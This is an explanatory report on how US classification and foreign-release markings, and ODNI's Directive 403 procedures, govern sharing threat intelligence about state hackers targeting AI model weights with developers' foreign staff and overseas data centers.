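# Allied release rules for threat intelligence given to multinational AI developers

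## What is releasability, and why does it matter to an AI developer with offices abroad?

Releasability is whether a piece of classified information may go to a particular foreign government, organization or person. One ally may be allowed to read a report that another may not, and two paragraphs on the same page can have different permitted readers. Governments wrote most release rules for dealings with other governments and their armed forces, but the rules now also affect what the companies building the most capable AI systems can learn about the people trying to steal from them.

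Suppose a US intelligence agency learns that hackers working for a foreign state intend to copy an AI developer's model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the working model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without having paid to train it. The agency has the addresses of two of the group's servers, an account of how the group broke into an earlier victim, and an intercepted message suggesting that an employee is helping. Four people could act on this: an American in San Francisco who controls access to the weights, a British engineer in London who writes the rules that detect intrusions, an Indian citizen in Zürich who searches the company's logs for signs of attack, and the Norwegian manager of a data center where the company rents machines. The agency may want all four to know. It can tell the American fairly easily if she holds a clearance,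 but telling any of the others raises further legal questions.

The case is invented, but the staffing is realistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised a job in Zürich titled *Senior/Staff Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence*. The advertisement describes the company as one of the world's most interesting targets for state hackers and advanced criminals. The engineer will sort incoming intelligence from several sources, including governments. The listed requirements don't include a clearance or a particular nationality.

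It is debatable how much such intelligence would help. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) list intelligence-sharing and access to official staff vetting among the ways a government could help developers without imposing security standards on them. They expect such voluntary help to achieve less than enforced standards, because it improves security only in certain areas and only at firms that choose to take part.

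### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that Congress has legislated on parts of the US classification system, but Presidents have more often set the rules by executive order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Order 13526* (2010) sets three levels according to the damage that an unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Confidential for damage. Not all allies use the same levels. The United Kingdom's are Official, Secret and Top Secret. The US order also presumes that leaking information supplied by a foreign government causes damage, so a British tip about a hacking group is sensitive as soon as the US government receives it.

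According to The IT Law Wiki, a person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. The eligibility finding, usually called a clearance, covers information only up to a set level, so someone cleared to Secret may not read Top Secret. The need-to-know condition further limits what a person may read within that level. A developer's head of security and its head of government relations might hold the same clearance, but only the head of security would have grounds to read a report on the servers that a hacking group uses.

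Releasability is a separate test from clearance. A clearance is a judgment about a person's reliability, while releasability depends on whether the originator, the agency or government that produced the intelligence and keeps a say over where it goes, has agreed to let a given foreign recipient have it. A British official with her own government's highest clearance may not read a US report, even one classified no higher than Secret, if the originator has restricted it to Americans. Equally, a British engineer with no clearance may not see a report that Washington has approved for the United Kingdom. A developer that gets its London security team cleared still needs the originator's agreement before the team can read a US report.

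### Disclosure and release

*Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, distinguishes disclosure from release. Disclosure means showing or telling a foreign recipient something without leaving a copy, while release means giving them a copy to keep. For example, an official who describes a planned theft to a foreign counterpart in a meeting has disclosed the intelligence, and has released it if they leave the report behind.

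Computer security depends on keeping copies of intelligence much more than diplomacy does. A minister may need only what she remembers from a briefing, but an engineer needs a copy of a server address to search three months of logs for it or program a firewall to block it.

The directive also covers only intelligence that goes to "foreign entities", which it defines as foreign governments, international bodies made up of sovereign states, and any others that the Director adds. Foreign nationals and foreign contractors with no tie to a state are not included unless the Director designates them. The British engineer in the example is therefore not a foreign entity, and a decision to share a report with the British government does not extend to her. The rules that apply to her concern employees and company premises, and different officials administer them.

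The widest regular intelligence sharing between governments takes place in the Five Eyes, a partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Membership makes release more likely but not automatic. The five countries also publish advice that anyone can read. In June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies jointly warned that frontier AI could change the risk of cyber attack within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). A public warning can reach every engineer at every developer, whatever their nationality, but it can also reach the attackers, which is a good reason to leave out the server addresses and the name of the suspected employee.

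### Four kinds of threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about attackers' identities, aims, methods and targets. Dividing it into four kinds helps because each is useful to different people inside a company and poses different risks to an agency that shares it.

Technical indicators are traces left by an attacker's equipment, such as the address of a control server, a web domain that appears in phishing emails, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A defender loads them into the company's network monitoring software, blocks whatever matches, and searches old records for earlier visits. Much of this work is automated, and Anthropic wants its Zürich engineer to build the pipelines for it. Indicators become outdated quickly because an attacker can rent a new server in an afternoon. They are also hard to confine, since once a company adds an address to its detection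 system, copies may end up in every office and data center where that system runs.

Attackers take longer to change their methods than their servers. A report might describe how a group telephones the help desk, poses as an employee who has lost a phone, and then uses the new login to reach the machines on which engineers build software. With that description, defenders can search their own network for the same sequence of events, write detection rules that still work after the attacker changes servers, and tighten the help desk's identity checks. Ordinary security engineers do this work, often a good number of them, and they need enough detail to recognize the behavior.

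Information about attribution and intent, meaning who the attackers are and what they are after, helps a developer decide where to put its effort, though it doesn't stop attacks directly. A group that wants customers' conversations will target different machines from a group that wants the model weights, and a state service with years to spend may try to recruit an employee where a criminal gang would move on to an easier victim. A head of security who knows the attackers' aim can move staff to the right system or delay giving a new office access to the weights. Only a few senior people need this information. Sharing it is also often riskiest for the agency, because knowledge of a plan may come from an intercepted message or a person close to the planners, and the attackers may work out which.

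A company warned about a named insider can restrict that person's access, preserve records of what he has copied, and begin its own inquiry. Anthropic's job posting *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* describes investigations that combine technical analysis with sensitive interviews, and it places the job in San Francisco, New York or Seattle. Those locations suit a US agency that would rather speak to someone in the United States. But if the suspect works in London, somebody there probably has to help, and that person may be British. A company can also restrict an employee's access on the basis of one sentence from an official, but it would struggle to justify dismissing him if it isn't allowed to see the evidence or repeat it to a tribunal.

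### Where the developers are

All three of the developers described here are US companies or belong to one. Their staff and machines are much more widely spread.

Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco and is a public benefit corporation, a US corporate form that commits a company to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its London office had more than 200 people in April 2026, 60 of them AI researchers, and the company was taking a new building with room for about 800, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Fast AI Jobs' *Anthropic Security Engineer Jobs* (2026) lists threat-intelligence posts in New York, from April, and in Zürich, from June. Anthropic's *EMEA Security Operations Coordinator* describes a London post that covers the offices in London, Dublin and Zürich and deals with government agencies and emergency services across five countries.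 Ireland and Switzerland are neutral, and neither belongs to NATO or the Five Eyes.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its main headquarters in San Francisco and its European headquarters in Dublin. It plans to make London its largest research center outside the United States, as Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reported in February, when it had around 30 researchers there. Its total London staff numbered about 200 by April, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* gives the new office's capacity as 544. The company's chief research officer told City AM, in *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, that the London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. Those staff are likely to need access to valuable code and models, which makes them likely targets.

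Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, belongs to an American company but has its main research base in London. City AM puts its UK workforce at about 2,000. Its careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, lists London first among its locations, ahead of the Bay Area, followed by others including Montreal, Toronto, Paris, Tokyo, Zürich and Bangalore. A US warning restricted to American citizens could leave out much of the laboratory's leadership and many of the people who know its systems best. The British government could warn the London staff using its own intelligence, but anything it had received from the United States would still be subject to US conditions.

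Data centers add places where the company may have few employees of its own. Google's list of sites includes Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, as well as Waltham Cross, just north of London. Google's *Our new Waltham Cross data center* (2025) says that site opened in September 2025. Baxtel's *Google*, an entry in an industry directory, gives October 2026 as the date when a new campus at Skien, Norway, first operates. Google DeepMind says it trains its models and delivers them to users on Google's global infrastructure. A machine that answers users' requests needs the model's weights, or part of them, so some of these sites probably hold weights, though the list of locations does not show which.

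Norway is a useful test because it belongs to NATO but not to the Five Eyes, and because ownership of a planned AI data center there is complicated. In 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced a data center at Narvik with 230 megawatts of planned capacity and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The cloud company Nscale would build it, with OpenAI as an early customer. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported that OpenAI and Nscale had never concluded a deal for the capacity and that Microsoft had taken it instead. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* then quoted OpenAI as saying it would get computing power in Norway through Microsoft.

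*Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers, listed the site in August as still under construction, with Nscale as the likely owner of the chips and Microsoft as the likely user. In September, the Norwegian trade journalist Fenstad (2026) still called OpenAI a customer in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. Both descriptions could be right if OpenAI buys its share from Microsoft. A warning about the building could then concern OpenAI's weights on machines that Microsoft rents from Nscale, whose largest shareholder is the Norwegian company Aker. The people best placed to check the doors and cabling might not work for any of the American companies.

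OpenAI's position in Britain is nearly the reverse. It has researchers there, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that it paused its main British data center project in April 2026. When OpenAI shares a warning with Britain, the main question for now is who may read it. In Norway, the harder question may be which company and which building can receive it.

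### Three questions for any warning

Before a classified warning can reach a particular desk abroad, it has to pass three questions.

1. May this country have it? The originator has to agree to the foreign government concerned. In the invented case it might approve the United Kingdom and refuse Norway and Switzerland, or approve the server addresses for all three and keep the intercepted message for Americans.
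2. May this person see it? The reader needs a clearance at the right level and a need to know, and the reader's citizenship may rule out material that the country where he works is allowed to have. The Indian engineer in Zürich would face this difficulty even if Switzerland were an approved recipient.
3. May this site hold it? A permitted reader still needs a permitted room and, for anything electronic, a permitted computer system. Under the US order nobody may take classified information from the controlling agency's premises without permission, as The IT Law Wiki notes. An open-plan office in London does not qualify merely because cleared people work in it, and neither does a rented machine hall in Narvik.

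## What do the markings on a US intelligence report permit?

Whether a country may have a US intelligence report depends first on the codes marked on it. US intelligence agencies put these codes at the top and bottom of each page and at the start of each paragraph, and an official who wants to warn a developer has to work from them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues the codes and defines each one in its *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016).

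That edition took effect on 31 December 2016. ODNI released it, with some deletions, in July 2021 under the Freedom of Information Act, and it appears to be the latest public edition. ODNI is supposed to review the manual at least once a year, so the agencies may well be using a newer one. Durso (2019) filed a records request, *CAPCO Register and Manual*, under the manual's older name for whichever edition was then valid. ODNI sent a final response, but the public request page does not identify the edition.

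The main rules seem to have lasted. In August 2026, eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, the government's online text of the federal regulation, still required writers to mark every paragraph of a classified document. The National Archives' *CUI Registry* lists the same four release markings as the manual and repeats the manual's rule for recent intelligence without a release marking.

### How to read a marking

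The line at the top and bottom of the first page is the banner, and it covers the whole document. An agency may give an inside page its own marking, which covers only that page. A portion mark is a shorter code in parentheses before a paragraph, title, bullet point or chart, and it covers only that item.

Banners and portion marks list their parts in the same order. A double slash separates categories, a single slash separates two markings in the same category, and commas separate countries. Suppose the report on the planned theft of model weights has this banner:

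**TOP SECRET//SI//FGI GBR//ORCON/REL TO USA, GBR**

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | The highest classification level of anything in the document |
| SI | "Special intelligence", mainly from intercepted communications. A reader needs separate admission to this material as well as a Top Secret clearance |
| FGI GBR | The document contains information from the British government |
| ORCON | The originator controls any sharing beyond the approved recipients |
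| REL TO USA, GBR | The originator has approved release to the United Kingdom |

Markings for special access programs and nuclear information would come between SI and FGI. Markings from outside the intelligence agencies, such as LAW ENFORCEMENT SENSITIVE, would come last. Writers leave out any category that doesn't apply, so SECRET//NOFORN is a complete banner.

A list of countries always starts with USA, followed by three-letter country codes in alphabetical order and then codes for groups. FVEY stands for the Five Eyes, and ACGU stands for the Five Eyes without New Zealand (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States). REL TO USA is not a valid marking by itself, because it names no foreign recipient.

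In portion marks, TS, S, C and U stand for Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Unclassified, and NF, OC and PR stand for NOFORN, ORCON and PROPIN. A paragraph marked (S//NF) is Secret and cannot be shared with foreigners. One marked (S//REL) is Secret and can be released to the countries listed in the banner, and anyone who copies the paragraph into another document has to write out the full list.

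The first page also has a block that gives the name or identifier of the person who classified the document, the basis for the classification and the date when it should end. The block must also give the agency and office of origin if they are not obvious. An FBI agent who wants to tell a developer more than the markings allow can use the block to find out whom to ask.

### NOFORN and REL TO

NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", is the most restrictive release marking. Without the originator's permission, nobody may pass the information in any form to a foreign government, a foreign organization or anyone who is not a US citizen. The rule excludes a permanent resident at a company's San Francisco headquarters as well as a British engineer in London.

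The words "in any form" mean that a cleared American cannot get around the marking by paraphrasing the intelligence for a colleague abroad. US rules treat a paraphrase of classified information as a new classified document, which keeps the original restrictions.

A NOFORN marking doesn't give every cleared American access to a report either. The access rules for agencies' computer systems in ODNI's manual require users of NOFORN material to have a US affiliation and to support a federal, state, local or tribal government body. A contractor can qualify, but an American security chief whose company does no government work probably couldn't open the report through an account on such a system, so an official would have to share it with her some other way.

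The REL TO marking lists the countries or international organizations to which the originator has agreed to release the information. For all others, the information is NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals), so the marking REL TO USA, GBR does not permit release to Norway. According to ODNI's policy guidance on release markings, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, the originator may base approval on a standing arrangement with the foreign partner or on a decision about that one piece of intelligence.

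REL TO has codes for countries, alliances and coalitions, but none for companies. GBR therefore covers the British government but not a developer's engineer in London. Her American colleague may not send her a copy either, because any further foreign sharing needs the originator's permission. The marking still helps her a little, because British officials can read the report and then ask Washington what they may tell her.

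### RELIDO and DISPLAY ONLY

RELIDO stands for "releasable by information disclosure official". It lets a senior official with authority over foreign release decide whether to share the intelligence without consulting the originator. The marking does not itself approve release. Until the official decides, ODNI wants computer systems to treat the material as NOFORN unless it also carries REL TO or DISPLAY ONLY.

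ODNI's guidance strongly encourages using RELIDO because it speeds up release decisions. An originator can also combine it with REL TO. A paragraph marked REL TO USA, GBR/RELIDO is already approved for Britain, and a senior official could add Norway without consulting the originator. For a company with a data center at Narvik, this is about the most useful marking after one that already lists NOR.

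DISPLAY ONLY permits disclosure to the named countries but not release, so they may not keep a copy. The material must stay under US control and be stored under US rules. A computer system that cannot prevent copying should block all access. The marking could work for a briefing on the attackers' aims, but it is nearly useless for server addresses.

The originator can set different terms for different countries in one marking. REL TO USA, GBR/DISPLAY ONLY NOR, for example, would let Britain keep a paragraph but let Norway only view it.

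### ORCON, ORCON-USGOV and PROPIN

Some controls restrict sharing with Americans too. Intelligence marked ORCON ("originator controlled") can't go beyond its original distribution without the originator's permission, except to some recipients whom ODNI policy approves in advance. Finished analysis with this marking must list its recipients. If the developer isn't on the list, an FBI agent who holds the report has to ask the originator before showing it to the company, even if everyone in the room is a cleared US citizen.

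ORCON also narrows a foreign release. When a report is marked both ORCON and REL TO USA, GBR, the originator has approved release only to the British recipients on the original distribution. Another British agency, or a company, would need the originator's permission. An originator may not combine ORCON with RELIDO, which lets someone else make the release decision that ORCON reserves for the originator.

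ODNI requires originators to reduce the effect of distribution restrictions. Under its *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), the directive behind the manual, an originator who restricts distribution should separate the substance of the intelligence from the sources and methods, for instance by writing a tearline, a version for wider sharing.

ORCON-USGOV is a looser version of ORCON. The originator approves in advance any sharing within the executive branch, and the sharing of finished analysis with the congressional intelligence committees. If an agency intercepted a message about a planned theft and marked its report this way, the report could reach the FBI or the government's civilian cyber security agency without a separate request. The advance approval doesn't cover companies, so an agency with a contact at the developer could receive the warning but would still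 need the originator's approval to pass it on.

The PROPIN marking, "caution-proprietary information involved", protects business information that a firm or other private source gave the government in confidence. The material may not leave the federal government in any form unless both the originator of the intelligence and the provider of the business information agree. Contractors may not receive it without that consent, whatever work they do for the government.

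This could easily affect a warning to an AI developer. In the invented case, the account of how the group broke into an earlier victim may rest on that victim's network records. If the victim is a rival developer, the records might show how it stores its weights or which supplier runs its machines, and it could reasonably refuse to let a competitor see them. The American in San Francisco and the Norwegian manager at the data center would both be barred from seeing the account, because citizenship makes no difference here. But a developer that reports its own break-in gets the same protection, which may make it more willing to hand over its records.

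### Classified material with no release marking

Originators have to put a release marking on finished analysis that they distribute outside their own agency. The requirement does not extend to everything else, such as raw reports and internal papers, and a useful server address may turn up in one of those. Anyone who reuses unmarked classified material in new analysis has to apply a default:

| Unmarked classified material | Default |
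|---|---|
| Created on or after 28 June 2010, with no other control | RELIDO |
| Created on or after 28 June 2010, with another control such as ORCON or PROPIN | NOFORN |
| Created before 28 June 2010 | NOFORN |
| Information from a foreign government | NOFORN |

A decision or instructions from the originating agency override the defaults. For material other than finished analysis, officials follow the terms on which they received it, or use the defaults if they don't know those terms.

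"Other control" includes special access programs, nuclear markings and dissemination controls such as ORCON, but not the compartments for sensitive intelligence. A recent report marked only TOP SECRET//SI therefore defaults to RELIDO, although very few people are allowed to read it.

ODNI's 2013 directive applies the RELIDO rule to all unmarked finished analysis from 28 June 2010 onwards, with no exception for reports that carry other controls. ODNI's manual adds that exception, so officials using it would treat an unmarked ORCON paragraph as NOFORN. A developer would be unwise to count on the directive's broader wording.

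Under either default, an employee in London cannot read the intelligence straight away. With RELIDO, a senior disclosure official can approve release on their own, while with NOFORN the request goes back to the originator. The June 2010 cutoff will seldom matter for a warning about frontier AI, since nearly all of the intelligence will be newer, but it could affect the early history of a hacking group that has been active for twenty years.

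If Britain passes on a tip about the hacking group and an American analyst puts it in a US report without a release marking, the tip becomes NOFORN. US officials then may not give it back, even to Britain, without approval from the responsible agency. To avoid this, the analyst must get Britain's agreement to further sharing and include GBR in the paragraph's release list. Sharing the tip with a third country may also require British consent.

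### How the paragraphs determine the banner

The banner follows from the portion marks. Suppose the report in the invented case has three paragraphs:

- (S//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR) The addresses of two servers that the group uses.
- (S//REL TO USA, GBR) An account of how the group broke into its earlier victim.
- (TS//SI//NF) The intercepted message that suggests an employee is helping.

The writer marks the banner with the highest classification of any paragraph, which is Top Secret, and carries over the SI compartment. The writer also uses the most restrictive release marking, which is NOFORN. The banner is therefore TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN, even though Britain may receive two of the three paragraphs.

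If the writer removes the intercepted message, the classification level drops to Secret and the SI marking disappears. The new banner includes only the countries on both remaining lists, which leaves out Australia, so it becomes SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR. The paragraph with the server addresses keeps its longer list, so an official could still extract that paragraph and send it to Australia.

A foreign country may have the whole document only if it is on every paragraph's list. Here the lists are {AUS, GBR} and {GBR}, so only Britain may have it. A NOFORN paragraph has an empty list, so no foreign country may have a document that contains one. The same is true if two paragraphs have no country in common. If the server addresses were releasable only to Norway and the account of the break-in only to Britain, the banner would be NOFORN even though neither paragraph is.

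ODNI's manual has rules for less tidy mixtures:

- FVEY counts as its member countries. A paragraph for FVEY and another for USA, GBR give REL TO USA, GBR.
- RELIDO reaches the banner only if every paragraph that counts toward the release marking has it. One RELIDO paragraph beside one marked only REL TO USA, GBR gives NOFORN.
- If Britain may keep one paragraph and only see another, the banner is DISPLAY ONLY GBR.
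- A classified paragraph with no release marking, beside one marked REL TO, gives NOFORN. An unclassified paragraph with no controls has no effect.

Facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive together, so the writer may have to give a whole document a higher classification or tighter controls than any of its paragraphs has, and explain why. For example, a list of rented servers and a list of AI companies might each be unclassified, but a document that matches the servers to the companies may reveal which developer the attackers have chosen and how much the agency knows.

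A developer that hears of a NOFORN report therefore learns only that at least some of it is restricted, or that its paragraphs have no foreign recipient in common. It is better off asking its government contact about the part it needs, such as the server addresses, than about the whole report. Whether that part can be released depends heavily on how the analyst divided the text. If the paragraph on servers included a single sentence about the intercepted message, that paragraph could not be released to Britain and Australia. Under ODNI's directive, writers are to keep restricted and unrestricted information in separate portions as far as they can, and to use the least restrictive controls that are appropriate.

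ODNI encourages and expects holders of a report to object if they think a marking is wrong. This helps an official or a cleared employee who has the document, but it does little for the engineer in London, who may not know that the report exists.

If the originator agrees to a new foreign recipient, a disclosure official can change the marking. Under ODNI's guidance, the official must do this before the document leaves the US government, and the agency keeps a version with the original marks. The stated reason is to protect US intelligence relationships. A country list shows which partners the US trusted with a report and which it left out, and that might offend some of them.

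### NOFORN on unclassified information

Sending the developer unclassified information removes the need for clearances, but the citizenship bar can remain. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. Under the National Archives registry, agencies may mark CUI with NOFORN, REL TO, RELIDO and DISPLAY ONLY. Only agencies that may use RELIDO on classified intelligence may use it on CUI.

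CUI marked NOFORN may not go to foreign governments and organizations, foreign nationals or anyone else without US citizenship, the same restriction that applies to classified reports. Only the agency that designated the information may apply the control or approve its use. The registry's definition includes no exception for permission from the originator, though the agency can presumably lift a control it imposed.

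The Department of Defense's advice page *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* allows the marking on only a few kinds of unclassified information. Most concern nuclear matters or the national policy on disclosing military information to foreigners. But the list also includes unclassified intelligence that qualifies as CUI, which could cover a warning about hackers. The page advises staff to consider REL TO before applying NOFORN.

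A law enforcement agency might mark a warning about the suspected insider LAW ENFORCEMENT SENSITIVE NOFORN. This related marking protects sources and investigations, and bars foreign nationals from having the information without the agency's written permission. If the suspect works in London, the company's American investigator could receive an unclassified warning about him but would need that permission to show it to the British manager who controls his access.

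A developer can lawfully load an unclassified technical indicator, such as a server address, into its ordinary monitoring software, but not a classified one. If the unclassified address is marked NOFORN and engineers in London and Zürich can read the software's rules, the company has probably shared it with foreign nationals. To avoid this, it would have to hide the rule from those engineers or run it on a separate system that only US citizens administer. Either would be awkward for a security team that hands off work between time zones.

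The restriction is also easier to miss on an unclassified report than on a classified one. Under the 2016 manual, agencies still used FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY for unclassified information they withheld from the public, and had to wait for further guidance before using CUI markings. The Pentagon has since adopted the CUI system. DoD's *Controlled Unclassified Information Markings* (2024) requires only the letters CUI at the top and bottom of each page, and puts NOFORN or REL TO USA, FVEY in a small block on the first page or cover. Paragraph marks are recommended but optional, so a company may receive a NOFORN document that doesn't show which paragraph caused the restriction.

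If the block contains no such control, anyone with an authorized and lawful government purpose may have the information, though that does not permit publication. Before forwarding anything, a developer should settle with the agency whether its foreign engineers have such a purpose when they defend its network.

Other controls in the registry depend on the reader's relationship to the government. FED ONLY limits information to federal employees and the armed forces. FEDCON also lets contractors receive it, but only for the purpose of their contract. A developer that sells a chatbot to a federal department might receive a FEDCON warning about that service but have no clear right to use the warning to protect model weights elsewhere.

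DL ONLY, for "dissemination list controlled", could suit a multinational developer well. It restricts information to the people and organizations on an attached list, which, unlike REL TO, can name a company or the British engineer herself. It replaces the other controls of this kind but cannot override limits in a law, a federal regulation or a government-wide policy. No public document shows an agency using such a list to share information with an AI developer's foreign staff.

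## Who decides whether an ally may receive US intelligence?

If a report's markings don't already allow release to an ally, a US official has to ask the agency that produced it for permission. Intelligence Community Directive 403, the Director of National Intelligence's 2013 policy on foreign disclosure and release, sets out the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) made the directive and more detailed guidance on applying it public only after a Freedom of Information Act request. ODNI still lists the guidance, with a notice that its policies are under review, so some details may change.

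### How an official asks for release

The head of an intelligence agency can approve the release of that agency's intelligence. A senior disclosure official appointed by the head can also approve it, as can foreign disclosure officers to whom that official delegates authority in writing.

Suppose the FBI wants Norway to have the two server addresses from the invented case, so that someone can check for them at Narvik. The originator has approved that paragraph only for Australia and Britain. Under the directive, the request would go as follows:

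1. The FBI asks the originator, either directly or through another government organization. If the FBI's foreign disclosure officer knows that other intelligence agencies have a stake in the information, the officer names them.
2. The originator weighs US security and foreign policy aims against the risk to its sources and methods. It consults agencies whose work the release could affect, including the CIA where the law gives the CIA's director a role.
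3. The originator normally answers a routine request within seven working days. If it needs longer, it has to explain the delay and say when it expects to decide. Exceptional cases may need a faster answer.
4. If the originator refuses, it gives written reasons. The FBI may then suggest other wording, such as the addresses without the dates on which the group used them, and the originator has to work with the FBI on the suggestion.
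5. If they still disagree, the FBI can appeal to the head of the originating agency and finally to the Director of National Intelligence, who has the last word.

Seven working days is a long time for intelligence as short-lived as a server address, and the deadline isn't firm. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), a study for the think tank CSIS that draws on more than 35 interviews, quotes a US official as saying that the process "can be a day, it can be a month". The time depends largely on how many agencies have to agree.

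A developer has no formal role in requesting or approving release. The directive describes requests from US government organizations and allows only government officials to make the decision. A cleared security chief in San Francisco therefore can't approve release to her own company's London office. She has to persuade the FBI or another agency to request it. If the originator refuses, the written reasons go to that agency, which may not be free to share them with her.

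### Standing arrangements with allies

An agency can have a standing arrangement with a foreign partner, often in a memorandum, that lists which topics the agency will share and at what classification levels. Under ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination*, releases that fit an existing arrangement generally need no further approval.

Before an arrangement can be extended to a new topic or country, the Director must approve it, after consultation with the CIA and other relevant agencies and a foreign policy review at the State Department. The agency that wants the change must set out the expected benefit to the United States, the security risks and any effect on privacy. For a smaller change, the agency's head can decide after giving the State Department, the CIA, ODNI and other affected agencies five business days' notice.

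An intelligence-sharing arrangement with Britain on foreign hackers would probably already cover an attack on an AI developer, but one limited to terrorism, for example, would not. No public document shows whether any such arrangement mentions AI developers.

The Director can also order releases in response to a particular event, for example when the National Security Council asks. If one group were attacking developers in several countries, this could save a lot of time, because one decision could cover many reports and recipients.

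### The tests for release

ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (policy guidance 403.1) sets out what officials should consider. Release must be consistent with US foreign policy and security goals and bring the United States an identifiable benefit. That benefit could include getting comparable information in return, supporting an alliance, or helping US counterintelligence.

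A warning about an American developer's machines in Norway should pass this test fairly easily, since Norwegian authorities can investigate on site. A warning about an attack on a purely Norwegian AI company would need a different justification, such as the value of the alliance.

Officials also have to judge whether the foreign government is able and willing to give the intelligence substantially the same protection as the United States does. They can consult a counterintelligence assessment, for instance, or the US embassy's view. In exceptional cases, Directive 403 allows release to a country with weak safeguards if the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage from a leak.

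As part of adequate protection, the recipient must promise not to pass the intelligence to another government "or any other party", including a company, without the originator's approval, and to use it only for the stated purpose. If the FBI requests the addresses only so that Norway can defend government networks, Norwegian officials can't use them to warn the operator of a private data center. The FBI would do better to name the operator in the same request and ask for permission to tell it.

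### What officials may not release

Some intelligence cannot be released even if it passes these tests. Other releases need approval from the Director, who first consults the head of the originating agency and sometimes refers the matter to the National Security Council. The table lists the main categories, with examples of how each might come up in a warning to an AI developer.

| Intelligence | Rule | Example |
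|---|---|---|
| Collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Barred unless the Act or its court permits release | Messages from a hacker's account with a US email provider |
| Non-public information about a US person | Barred unless intelligence and privacy rules permit release | The name of an American employee under suspicion |
| Grand jury information | Barred unless Justice Department guidelines permit release | Bank records that prosecutors obtained through a grand jury |
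| Received from another government | Barred without that government's consent | A server address that Australia supplied |
| About the recipient country | Needs the Director's approval | Evidence that a British official is helping the hackers |
| Likely to endanger current diplomatic, military or police work | Needs the Director's approval | A report that would alert an insider whom the FBI is watching |
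| Identifies a source, or sensitive details of a collection system | Needs the Director's approval | A message that shows whose telephone the agency intercepted |

The rule on US persons could affect almost any warning about the big developers. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, counts citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States as US persons. A warning that names OpenAI as the target therefore contains information about a US person. Agencies have procedures for sharing such information, so the rule adds a check but doesn't prevent a warning. Byman found that the FBI has particular trouble sharing with foreign partners because so much of its information concerns US citizens. This is a problem for developers, who are likely to deal with the FBI when they suspect an insider.

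Intelligence about the recipient country raises a different problem. If the hackers have bribed a British official to learn how Google DeepMind protects its models, Britain is best able to stop them. But sharing the report might also reveal that the United States has been collecting intelligence on British officials, or has learned something about them that the British government has not. The guidance restricts the release of such intelligence, with exceptions for intelligence that the two countries produced together, or that the United States obtained with the other country's help or consent or at its request. The Director can also approve release if there is a clear and overriding benefit to the United States.

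The scope of this rule is unclear. A report about a rented server in London is probably not intelligence about Britain, but a report about a British employee of a private company is harder to classify. The guidance has no definition that would settle the second case.

### Why approval for Britain does not cover a British employee

Directive 403 governs the release of US intelligence to "foreign entities", mainly governments and international organizations. The engineer in London is not a foreign entity under the directive because she isn't affiliated with a state and the Director hasn't designated her as one.

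A company can't treat an employee without US citizenship like its American staff just because the directive on foreign release excludes her. The exclusion doesn't give her permission to read anything. NOFORN still applies to her, and separate rules govern when she may see classified material.

The marking REL TO USA, GBR permits release only to the British government, through official channels and with the usual bar on passing the report to other parties. A developer's London subsidiary is another party, even if it is a British company with an all-British staff. The marking alone therefore does not allow either the American parent company or the British government to give the report to the subsidiary. The originator could approve either transfer, but only if someone in government requests it.

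The directive doesn't define "affiliated", so it is unclear whether some people and companies qualify. An engineer on loan to a British government agency would presumably count as affiliated while she works there. A subsidiary that sells software to a British ministry has a weaker case, and relying on it would be risky.

The Director has the power to designate other recipients, and could designate the London security team of a particular developer as a foreign entity. Disclosure officers could then consider releasing reports to the team directly. This looks like the simplest solution, but no public document shows the Director doing it for an AI developer, and the team would still need clearances and a suitable place to keep the reports.

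### Release in an emergency

If there is no time for the normal procedure, the head of an intelligence agency or a deputy with that authority can release intelligence with any markings to a foreign entity that would not otherwise be eligible. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* permits this in response to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland. Its examples are events expected within 24 hours, including danger to American or allied civilians and damage to US or friendly foreign critical infrastructure, facilities or equipment.

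A plan to start a fire in a Norwegian data center tonight could well qualify as an emergency. The theft of model weights would be much harder to qualify, because copying them damages no equipment and doesn't directly threaten anyone's life. An official would have to argue that stopping the theft was a matter of homeland defense, which might be easier if the model could help someone build a weapon. That argument would fail for a theft planned for next month, because under the guidance, preparing for something more than 24 hours away is not an emergency.

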